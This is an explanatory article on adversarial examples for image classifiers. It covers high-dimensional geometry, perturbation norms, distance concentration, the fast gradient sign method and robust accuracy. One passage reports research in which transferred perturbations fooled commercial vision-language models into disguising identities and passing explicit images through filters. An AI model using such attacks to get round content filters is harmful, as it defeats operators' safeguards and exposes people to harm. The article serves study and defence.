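# High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples: Why Changes People Cannot See Flip an Image Classifier

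## Images as points and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence, although a person sees no difference or only faint noise. Researchers have studied the effect in deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. One long-standing explanation starts from geometry. A computer represents an image as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where distance and volume behave differently than they do in three dimensions.

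### From pixels to a point

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In the usual 8-bit encoding, a greyscale pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel holds three such numbers, for red, green and blue. Dividing by 255 scales every number to between 0 and 1, and writing the numbers out row by row turns the grid into a list. The list's length is the input's dimension, d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and one of 224 by 224 has d = 150,528. Both sizes are standard in this field. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, uses the smaller, and many networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, take the larger.

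Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 3,072 numbers fixes a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the numbers are the point's coordinates. Since every coordinate is between 0 and 1, all images of a given format lie in a cube with sides of length 1. The cube contains every photograph anyone could take at that resolution, along with a vast amount of static.

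A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns one label from a fixed set, normally by computing a score for every label and choosing the highest. All the points with the same label make up the decision region for that label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. If an image is close to the boundary, a small change can move it to the other side.

An attacker usually chooses the push using the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the model's score changes as each input coordinate changes. A small increase in a coordinate's brightness raises the score if its rate is positive and lowers it if the rate is negative. Developers also compute gradients when they train a network, but they measure how the error depends on the network's internal weights and adjust those weights, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. A single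 computation gives the direction in which to change each of the 150,528 coordinates.

### Three measures of one change

The list of changes added to an image, one number per coordinate, is the perturbation. Researchers measure its size in several ways:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single coordinate.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
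- The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 distance divided by d, or in other words the average squared change per coordinate.

Suppose every coordinate moves by 8/255, some up and some down. This is eight of the 255 steps of brightness, the limit for an attacker in most CIFAR-10 tests.

| Measure | 32 by 32 image, d = 3,072 | 224 by 224 image, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 0.031 |
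| MSE | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

The L-infinity distance and the MSE are the same for both images, but the L2 distance is seven times as large for the bigger one, because L2 equals √(d × MSE) and the bigger image has 49 times as many coordinates. An L2 distance therefore means little unless d is known. For any perturbation, L2 is at most √d times L-infinity, with equality only when every coordinate changes by the same amount.

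Very different changes can also have nearly the same L2 distance. Turning one black pixel white in a 32 by 32 picture changes three coordinates by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. The 8/255 change spread over the whole picture has almost exactly the same L2 distance and almost the same MSE. Only L-infinity clearly differs, at 1 for the white pixel and 0.031 for the spread-out change, and none of the three numbers measures what people see.

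*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between two random points in the cube as d/6. At d = 3,072 that is 512, so the L2 distance is about 22.6, and a perturbation of 1.74 is roughly 8% of it. The percentage is the same at d = 150,528 if each coordinate changes by the same amount. This comparison is rough, because random points in the cube look like static and photographs are not spread through it at random.

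### The discovery

Two groups with different backgrounds described such attacks on neural networks in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, came from computer security, where spammers and malware authors had been adapting to filters for years. Earlier work had dealt with linear classifiers and a few related types. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient to attack any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. Their procedure changes a malicious sample in small steps that lower its score for "malicious", and pulls it back whenever it moves beyond a set distance from the original.

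Their main test was on PDF files, which a classifier sorted into harmless and malicious by counting keywords. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier. For illustration, they also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, greyscale images with d = 28 × 28 = 784, and altered a "3" until the classifier read it as a "7". They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white. The distance limit represented the attacker's effort, and the change did not have to be invisible.

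Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the study of invisible changes in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which gave adversarial examples their name. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to be stable very close to its training images, since a tiny change to a photograph does not turn one object into another. To test this, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 distance, that would produce it while keeping every coordinate between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used an approximation. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a close copy that was hard to distinguish from the original and that the network got wrong.

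One of the networks was AlexNet, then a leading classifier for ImageNet. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the square root of the mean squared error, and it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two brightness steps. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures shown in their paper "ostrich".

Some perturbations also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues built six small digit classifiers, made adversarial digits for each one and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The weakest classifiers would have made some of those mistakes anyway, but a fair number of the examples did carry over, some even to networks trained on an entirely different set of digit images.

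The best-known picture on the subject comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a photograph of a panda using the gradient of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. They kept only the sign of each entry of the gradient and moved every coordinate of the photograph by the same small amount in the direction that would increase the network's error. GoogLeNet then mislabelled the panda. The amount was 0.007 on the network's own numerical scale, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image, or 1/255 (about 0.004) on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 224 by 224 image, changing every coordinate by this step gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, an eighth of the figure in the table.

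An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that size. In the panda picture, no coordinate moved by more than the smallest amount the file can record, yet the label changed. They explained that very many tiny changes can add up inside a model.

### Invisible, harmless to people, or noise-like

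Descriptions of adversarial examples often mix up three claims. The first is that the change is invisible, so a person comparing the two images cannot tell which one was altered. The second, which is weaker, is that people can see the change but still give the same answer as before. The third is that the perturbation itself looks like noise, with nothing in it that resembles the wrong label.

Goodfellow and colleagues judged the change to the panda invisible. Their paper also contains handwritten digits with an easily visible change, in which every pixel moved by up to 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of these digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues say people read them easily, but report no test of this. Biggio and colleagues tried a second version of their attack, which also drew the altered digit towards known examples of the target class.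 The result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. This change is visible and does not look like noise, and "3" may no longer be the right answer.

Papers often show perturbations in amplified form. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, multiplied theirs by ten before printing them. The noise in such a figure is therefore easier to see than the noise in the altered photograph itself.

An adversarial example needs only the weaker claim, that the right answer stays the same. Researchers rarely check this by asking people about each image. They set a limit such as 8/255 and assume that no change within it alters the right answer. Salvatore and colleagues are careful to say that a small limit "often" makes the perturbation imperceptible, and elsewhere they claim only that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Conversely, when Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise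 to digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly.

### How far the problem persists

The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change up to a stated size. Nobody can try every such change, so testers run a set of strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where those failed. Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem in 2013. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than their other classifiers because the score was so flat in places that the gradient gave the attack no direction. The version of the attack that imitated harmless files got further.

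The public leaderboard *RobustBench: A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* has ranked defences since 2020 using a fixed set of four attacks. It lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255, which means the attacks found a successful perturbation for every image the network had classified correctly.

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers perturb the training images to mislead the network, then train it to label them correctly. They compute new perturbations as the network changes, so it learns to resist attacks on its current weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits and cut one network's error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

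Robust accuracy has improved slowly since then. In late 2020 the best figure on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 65.87%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, and the best reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so the attacks still flip about 18 images in every hundred. On ImageNet, where the limit is half as large at 4/255, the best model classifies 62.12% of images correctly under attack and 78.80% without it. The two leading models are also less accurate on unaltered images than the best conventional classifiers, by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so somebody may have done better since.

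The classifiers on that leaderboard are small by present standards, but evidence from 2026 suggests that large commercial systems are still vulnerable. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in words, process the image with a network called a vision encoder, which has the same weakness. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, reports that attacks reduce the performance of undefended models of this kind to near zero. Encoders with large-scale adversarial training on images and text hold up much better. Ordinary models also hold up surprisingly well if they apply random transformations to the image first.

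An attacker does not need access to the target's gradient. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed subtle perturbations on public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then showed the altered images to commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get explicit images past a filter, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Zhang and colleagues call the problem "largely unsolved". In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial GPT, Gemini and Claude models that anyone could use in a browser all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. That example was hand-picked, so it does not show how often the attack works.

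## How volume and distance change as dimensions are added

People usually call the difficulties of high-dimensional space "the curse of dimensionality". The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in 1957 with computer memory in mind. He worked on dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions, which requires a computer to store a value for every state a system might be in. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, use a grid to explain the problem. If N variables describe the state and the computer distinguishes M values of each, it has to store M^N numbers. With 100 values per variable, one variable needs 100 numbers, two need 10,000 and five need 10 billion. Even three variables, which need a million numbers, were too many for the computers of the day.

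A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^3,072 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. No data set can include more than a tiny fraction of them.

To avoid this problem, Bellman and Dreyfus approximated the function by a sum of polynomials and stored only the coefficients, instead of the function's value at every grid point. For five variables and polynomials up to the fifth degree, that takes 252 numbers instead of 10 billion. This reduction depends on the function being smooth enough for a few polynomials to describe it, so a method that assumes nothing about the function can't achieve it.

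Later writers use "curse of dimensionality" more broadly. Donoho (2000), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, applies it to the apparent impossibility of systematically searching a high-dimensional space, and of approximating or integrating a general function on it. He also lists "blessings", including concentration of measure, which keeps certain random fluctuations very small when there are many dimensions.

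### A small cube inside a big one

A cube with sides of length 1 has a volume of 1 in any number of dimensions. A smaller cube inside it with edge a has a volume of a^d in d dimensions, because each dimension multiplies the volume by a. To hold a fraction r of the total volume, the smaller cube needs an edge of a = r^(1/d). The lecture slides *Curse of Dimensionality* use this example for 3 and 10 dimensions. The table extends it to the number of dimensions in a small photograph and also gives the volume of a cube that spans a tenth of each axis.

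| d | Edge of a cube that holds 10% of the volume | Volume of a cube with edge 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 10^-10 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 10^-100 |
| 3,072 | 0.999 | 10^-3,072 |

In ten dimensions, a cube that holds a tenth of a unit cube's volume spans about 80% of every axis. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, the missing part of each axis is close to 2.3/d, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. At d = 3,072 that is 0.00075, about a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Shortening every axis by this amount removes 90% of the volume because the reduction is applied 3,072 times.

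This undermines one of the simplest prediction methods, which averages the answers of known examples near a new point. The method needs enough examples, and they must be close to the new point. If the examples are scattered evenly through a ten-dimensional cube, a box that contains 10% of them covers most of the range of every coordinate, so the average mixes examples that have little in common. A box that spans only 10% of each axis keeps the examples similar but contains only one in ten billion of them.

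If a million examples are spread uniformly through a cube with 3,072 dimensions, a smaller cube that contains one example on average still spans 99.6% of each axis, so it is not a local neighbourhood.

The number of samples needed to fill the space grows at the same rate. The course notes *Surprises in high dimensions* compare a line with a ten-dimensional cube. At a spacing of 0.01, 100 points cover the line, while the cube needs 100^10 points, which is 10^18 times as many. Even a coarse division soon produces more regions than there are samples. The slides describe a spam filter trained on 20 emails, with the range of each feature cut in two. One feature, such as the frequency of exclamation marks, gives two regions with an average of ten emails each. Five features give 32 regions, so at least 12 contain no email.

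All these figures apply to evenly scattered data and a method that has to learn about each region separately. An image classifier reaches high accuracy with far fewer photographs than those conditions would require, so at least one of them must not hold for images.

### Balls, corners and shells

The largest ball that fits in a cube touches the centre of every face. In two dimensions it is a disc covering π/4 of the square, or 79%. In three dimensions it fills 52% of the cube. In d dimensions the share is π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For d = 10 this gives π^5 / (1,024 × 120), about 0.25%. For d = 20 the ball fills one part in 40 million.

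The ball's share of the cube's volume shrinks toward zero because a random point in the cube tends to lie farther from the centre as dimensions are added, while the ball's radius stays at 0.5. Measured from the centre, each of the point's coordinates lies between -0.5 and 0.5 and adds 1/12 on average to the squared distance, so the average squared distance in d dimensions is d/12. The ball contains only points with a squared distance of at most 0.25, and the average exceeds that from four dimensions on. At d = 3,072 the average squared distance is 256, which puts a typical point about 16 from the centre.

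Textbooks often summarize this by saying that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional cube is in its corners, and *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions*, a textbook chapter, states it as a theorem. "Corners" here means everything in the cube outside the ball. At d = 3,072, the actual corners are 27.7 from the centre and a typical point is about 16 from it, so a typical point is far from every corner.

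In high dimensions, a ball's volume is also concentrated near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99^d, so the outer 1% of the radius contains a fraction 1 − 0.99^d of the volume.

| d | Share of a ball within 1% of its surface |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 3,072 | all but 4 parts in 10^14 |

The same chapter concludes that a layer whose thickness is the radius divided by d contains almost all the volume, but its formula gives 1 - 1/e, or about 63%. A layer three times as thick contains 95%.

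These results show that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near the ball's surface. They do not by themselves explain adversarial examples, because a classifier's decision boundary can run anywhere, and an image near the ball's surface need not be near that boundary.

### Distances between random points

Salvatore and colleagues give d/6 as the expected squared distance between two random points in the cube. The derivation takes only a few lines and also shows how little the distance varies.

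Along one coordinate, a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12. The difference between two such numbers, drawn independently, has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Because the mean is zero, 1/6 is also the average squared difference. The average fourth power of the difference is 1/15, so the squared difference has a variance of 1/15 - (1/6)^2 = 7/180.

The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared differences in all d coordinates. Means add, and so do variances if the coordinates are independent. The squared distance therefore has a mean of d/6 and a standard deviation of √(7d/180). At d = 3,072, the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is 10.9.

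The square root of 512 is 22.6. Near that value, a change of 1 in the squared distance changes the distance by about 1/(2 × 22.6), so a standard deviation of 10.9 in the squared distance becomes 0.24 in the distance. Two random points in this cube are therefore 22.6 apart, give or take 0.24.

Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the same result in general form. If the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, and the squared difference between two points in one coordinate has mean μ and variance σ², then the distance between the points has a variance of about σ²/(4μ). The spread therefore stays about the same as the number of dimensions, d, increases, while the distance grows with the square root of d.

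| d | Typical distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | 0.24 | 1.1% |
| 150,528 | 158.4 | 0.24 | 0.15% |

As dimensions are added to a cube with sides of fixed length, points in it move farther apart, and the distances between them vary less relative to their size. This is distance concentration, which people sometimes misdescribe as points crowding together. Other distributions behave similarly. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots 10,000 distances between points with normally distributed coordinates. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances are around 25, and none is below 20.

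### Nearest and farthest neighbours

If all distances are nearly equal, the nearest point is almost as far away as the farthest. In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a theorem about this in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that covers far more than random points in a cube. They worked in database research, where programmers were building elaborate indexes to find the stored item most similar to a query.

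The theorem applies to a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from the same distribution, and a query point chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point. Suppose that, for some fixed p > 0, the variance of D^p divided by the square of its mean goes to zero as the dimension d grows. Then, for any ε > 0, the farthest data point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest, with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

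The proof uses the ratio of each distance to its typical value, which approaches 1 under the stated condition. Because the number of data points is fixed, all the ratios approach 1 together, including the smallest and the largest, so the farthest distance divided by the nearest must also approach 1. Random points in the cube satisfy the condition with p = 2. The squared distance has variance 7d/180 and mean d/6, so the variance divided by the squared mean is 1.4/d, which goes to zero as d grows.

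The condition can hold even when the coordinates are not independent. It holds in an example by Beyer and colleagues where each coordinate includes half of the previous one, so that all the coordinates are correlated, and the variance increases from one coordinate to the next. It fails if all the coordinates of a point are equal, because the points then lie on a diagonal line and the problem is effectively one-dimensional.

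To see how many dimensions it takes for the effect to appear, Beyer and colleagues simulated it with a million data points and 1,000 queries. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. That ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller in ten dimensions, and about 4 in 20 dimensions. Their example with correlated dimensions gave almost the same results as the one with independent dimensions.

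A factor of 4 is still a usable difference, though, and the ratio approaches 1 slowly after that. At d = 3,072, a normal approximation puts the nearest of a million random points at about 21.5 from the query and the farthest at about 23.7, which is about 10% farther. This matters in practice because, as *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* points out, a little added noise is likely to change which points are closest.

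### Data with structure

Beyer and colleagues cautioned that, despite their theorem, nearest neighbours can still be meaningful in high dimensions. They named two important cases. The first is data in tight clusters, provided the query falls inside a cluster. The second is data with a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the points vary in only a few independent ways, however many coordinates describe them.

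Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger object more bluntly in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*. They argue that the case against nearest neighbours rests on over-restrictive assumptions, and that building an effective index for such searches is, in general, both meaningful and possible. The two groups disagree less than they seem to. The simulations showed that the theorem can hold even when coordinates are correlated. It does not apply to clustered data, because there the spread of distances stays in proportion to their average size as dimensions are added.

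Suppose cluster centres are scattered at random through the cube, and each data point is a centre with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every coordinate. (A few coordinates will fall outside the cube, which does not matter here.) The squared distance between two points in the same cluster averages 2 × 0.01 × d, or 0.02d. For points in different clusters, the distance between the centres adds an average of d/6, giving d/6 + 0.02d. At d = 3,072, the typical distance is 7.8 within a cluster and 23.9 between clusters. The ratio is about 3 at every d, because both squared distances are proportional to d.

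Concentration even helps in this case, because it keeps distances within clusters near 7.8 and those between clusters near 23.9, so the two sets of distances hardly ever overlap. The nearest neighbour is almost certain to come from the right cluster. Which member it is means little, and Beyer and colleagues recommend returning the whole cluster. If the query does not belong to any cluster, the earlier problem returns, because all the clusters are about equally far away.

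The second exception comes from another simulation by Beyer and colleagues, who placed the data on a flat two-dimensional sheet in a space of up to 100 dimensions. Two numbers determine each point, and every coordinate is a fixed mixture of them. Adding coordinates stretches the whole sheet without changing its shape much, so near points stay near relative to far ones. The ratio of farthest to nearest distance stayed at the level of one- or two-dimensional data throughout.

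Photographs have some structure of this kind. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and moving a camera or dimming a lamp changes thousands of coordinates together. Researchers have measured the intrinsic dimension of real images and of the regions that networks assign to them, and their results are directly relevant to the theorems in a later section.

Beyer and colleagues tested a collection of about 13,500 images, describing each by a colour histogram reduced to 64 numbers. For 85% of queries, more than half of the images were over three times as far away as the nearest one. Beyer and colleagues considered a factor of three small by the standards of two or three dimensions, and they left open whether the nearest image was a meaningful answer. Still, the contrast was much greater than in structureless data of the same dimension. With the same number of random points in a 64-dimensional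 cube, the typical point would be only about 1.4 times as far away as the nearest.

However, a low estimate of intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that distances stay spread out. Beyer and colleagues give the example of points placed at random on the corners of a cube. Isolated corners have a fractal dimension, one of the standard measures, of zero, yet the distances concentrate even more than for points spread through the whole cube. The measure fails to predict how distances behave when there are fewer points than corners, which is always the case in practice when d is large.

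### Evidence from learned embeddings

Most similarity searches today use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for texts or images. Developers train the network so that related items get similar lists. Each list often has 768 or more numbers, and search engines quickly find neighbours among millions of lists. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, call this a paradox, because classical theory predicts that such searches will fail.

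Lakshman and colleagues start their explanation from the quotient in the theorem, the variance of the distance divided by its squared mean. Beyer and colleagues proved that contrast disappears if this quotient goes to zero. Durrant and Kabán proved a converse in 2009: if the quotient does not go to zero and the database is large enough, contrast survives. The test for contrast therefore depends on the quotient, not the number of coordinates. Lakshman and colleagues extend this test to three more complicated forms of search, such as comparing whole sets of vectors, and report that experiments on synthetic and real embeddings agree with their predictions.

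In *VIBE*, a benchmark for search software, Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) compared relative contrast across models. Relative contrast is the average distance from a query to all stored items divided by the distance to its hundredth-nearest item. A value near 1 means that the query has no clear neighbours. Searches in image embeddings tended to have higher contrast than searches in text embeddings, although the image embeddings had 512 to 2,048 coordinates and the text embeddings 384 to 1,024. If the number of coordinates determined contrast, the image embeddings should have had lower contrast, or at least there should have been no clear difference.

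The comparison is limited because the collections differ in size and content as well as in dimension. Jääsaari and colleagues also used relative contrast to select a varied set of collections, so some of the variety comes from their selection. Embeddings are also trained to place related items close together, so an embedding can have good contrast even if the pixels it came from do not.

Lopez Fune reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about embeddings from experiments with 500 random points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, contrast declined and the ranking of neighbours became unstable. Lopez Fune used only synthetic points to isolate the effect of geometry, so the experiments confirm the calculation for random points but cannot show that the same happens in learned embeddings.

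### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Angles concentrate, just as distances do. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths.

In d-dimensional space, the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one has a typical size of 1/√d. The random direction can be represented by an arrow of length 1, with every direction equally likely, and the d perpendicular axes can be chosen so that one lies along the fixed direction. By Pythagoras, the squares of the arrow's d components add up to 1. No axis is favoured, so each square averages 1/d and each component has a typical size of 1/√d. The component along the fixed direction is the cosine of the angle.

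The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. In three dimensions that is 0.58, which allows nearly any angle. At d = 3,072 it is 0.018, or about one degree from a right angle, and at d = 150,528 it is 0.0026, or about a seventh of a degree. At d = 3,072, the chance of a cosine beyond 0.1 in either direction is about three in a hundred million.

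In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Each coordinate contributes a term to the cosine of the angle between two random directions. These terms are as often negative as positive, so over thousands of coordinates they mostly cancel, leaving the cosine near zero.

The cancellation requires arrows whose coordinates average zero, which Lopez Fune's derivation explicitly includes as a condition. Arrows from the all-black image to other images do not meet this condition, because none of their coordinates are negative. For any large d, the arrows from the black corner to two random points in the cube have a cosine of about 0.75, which is an angle of about 41 degrees. The arrows to the same two points from the mid-grey image at the centre are nearly perpendicular.

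Near-perpendicularity also explains the distance of 22.6. At d = 3,072, each random point is about 16 from the centre, and the arrows from the centre to the two points form nearly a right angle. The distance between the points is the long side of that triangle, about √(16² + 16²) = √512 ≈ 22.6.

In high dimensions, an attacker who picks a direction at random gets one that is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that matters, including the gradient of a given network.

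### The size of an 8/255 change

Distance concentration does not explain why adversarial perturbations look so small under the usual limit on each coordinate. The L2 size of an 8/255 change in every coordinate grows in proportion to √d, and so does the typical distance between two random points. Their ratio therefore stays at (8/255) × √6, or about 7.7%, for any d.

The change even grows relative to the spread of distances, which stays at 0.24. It is about 7 times the spread for a 32 by 32 image and 50 times the spread for a 224 by 224 image.

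How this affects a classifier depends on how the data are arranged. A simple classifier gives an input the label of its nearest stored example. An input goes from being nearer one example to being nearer another when it crosses the surface midway between them. Its distance from that surface is the difference between its squared distances to the two examples, divided by twice the distance between the examples. The table compares the input's distance from the surface for a million random points, where the second example is an average one, and for the clusters described above, where the second example belongs to another cluster.

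| L2 distance | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Change of 8/255 in every coordinate | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Input to midway surface, random points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Input to midway surface, clustered points | 10.7 | 75 |

Among random points, the perturbation is large enough to cross the surface, and the margin grows with d. Among clustered points, it covers about a sixth of the distance to the surface at either size, so no 8/255 change could move a point closer to an example from another cluster than to one from its own. Photographs do not form clusters this tidy, and a neural network does not classify by pixel distance. Still, an 8/255 change does not flip the clustered points' labels, even though they have the same 3,072 dimensions as the random points and their distances concentrate just as sharply.

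## How tiny pixel changes add up, and why random ones cancel

The basic operation in a neural network is a weighted sum. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the total on. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like a plain weighted sum. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to nearly the opposite property, the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which lets the output bend and jump in complicated ways as the input changes.

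### One weighted sum

A simple classifier can tell 3s from 7s with a single score, w·x = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wdxd. It outputs "7" if the score is above some threshold and "3" otherwise. A perturbation changes the score by the weighted sum of its entries, which is the same for every image.

Suppose no coordinate may change by more than e. The attacker can then settle each coordinate separately, raising it by e if its weight is positive and lowering it by e if its weight is negative. Every coordinate contributes e times the absolute value of its weight, and the score rises by

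e × (|w1| + |w2| + ... + |wd|) = e × m × d,

where m is the average absolute weight. No other change within the limit raises the score more. To lower the score, the attacker flips all the signs.

This perturbation has an L-infinity distance of e at any d, but the shift in the score is proportional to d if m stays the same. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many coordinates as a 32 by 32 one, so the same small change to each coordinate would move the score 49 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, which means hiding a message inside a picture. The score depends only on how well the input matches the weights, so a faint pattern that matches them perfectly can outweigh everything a person would notice.

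"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits (d = 784), with a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that favored the wrong digit raised the error rate to 99%.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of pixel weights, but for small changes its gradient serves as one. Many popular units are also linear over wide ranges. The ReLU, for example, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of ReLUs is made up of linear pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers prefer such units because they are easy to train. They guessed that an attack that is exact for a linear model would also work against a deep network.

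The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, produced the panda picture. It uses the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) in place of the list of weights. This takes one gradient calculation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a search.

| Model and data | e | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
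| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network uses units that return the largest of several weighted sums. Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 image values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a change of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

These error rates are now mainly of historical interest because testers use stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps like the attack of Biggio and colleagues. But the single-step attack succeeded even though the attacker computed its direction only at the starting point. That was evidence that a network's loss changes in much the same way over the whole step, as it would in a linear model.

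Networks behave almost linearly because of how people build and train them, though they do not have to. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around every training image while giving different images different labels. A linear classifier cannot do that. But ordinary training does nothing to favour such a function.

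### Why the shift grows like √d

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the average weight shrinks as d grows, so e × m × d grows more slowly than d. Before training, developers set the weights to random numbers, and they make these smaller for units with more inputs. The sum of d independent terms has d times the variance of one term, so if the weights did not shrink, the signal would grow from layer to layer until training failed. Developers therefore give the weights a variance proportional to 1/d, which makes a typical weight proportional to 1/√d. The sum of d absolute weights then grows like d/√d, or √d.

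For example, let the weights be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, and let e be 8/255. The average absolute value of a weight is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.8/√d, so the matched change shifts the score by about 0.8 × e × √d. If the attacker instead chooses the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The squared weights add up to about 1, so the squared contributions add up to about e², and the typical shift is about e.

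| | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute weight | 0.0144 | 0.0021 |
| Shift from matched signs | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Typical shift from random signs | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both perturbations change every coordinate by exactly 8/255, so they have the same L-infinity distance, L2 distance and MSE. The matched perturbation moves the score 44 times as far for the small image and 310 times as far for the large one.

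How much a shift matters depends on the typical size of the score. If each image is random static, with pixel values measured from mid-grey, the typical score is 0.29 in size at any d. The matched change is about five times that at d = 3,072 and 34 times at d = 150,528, while the random change is about a ninth of the typical score at either d.

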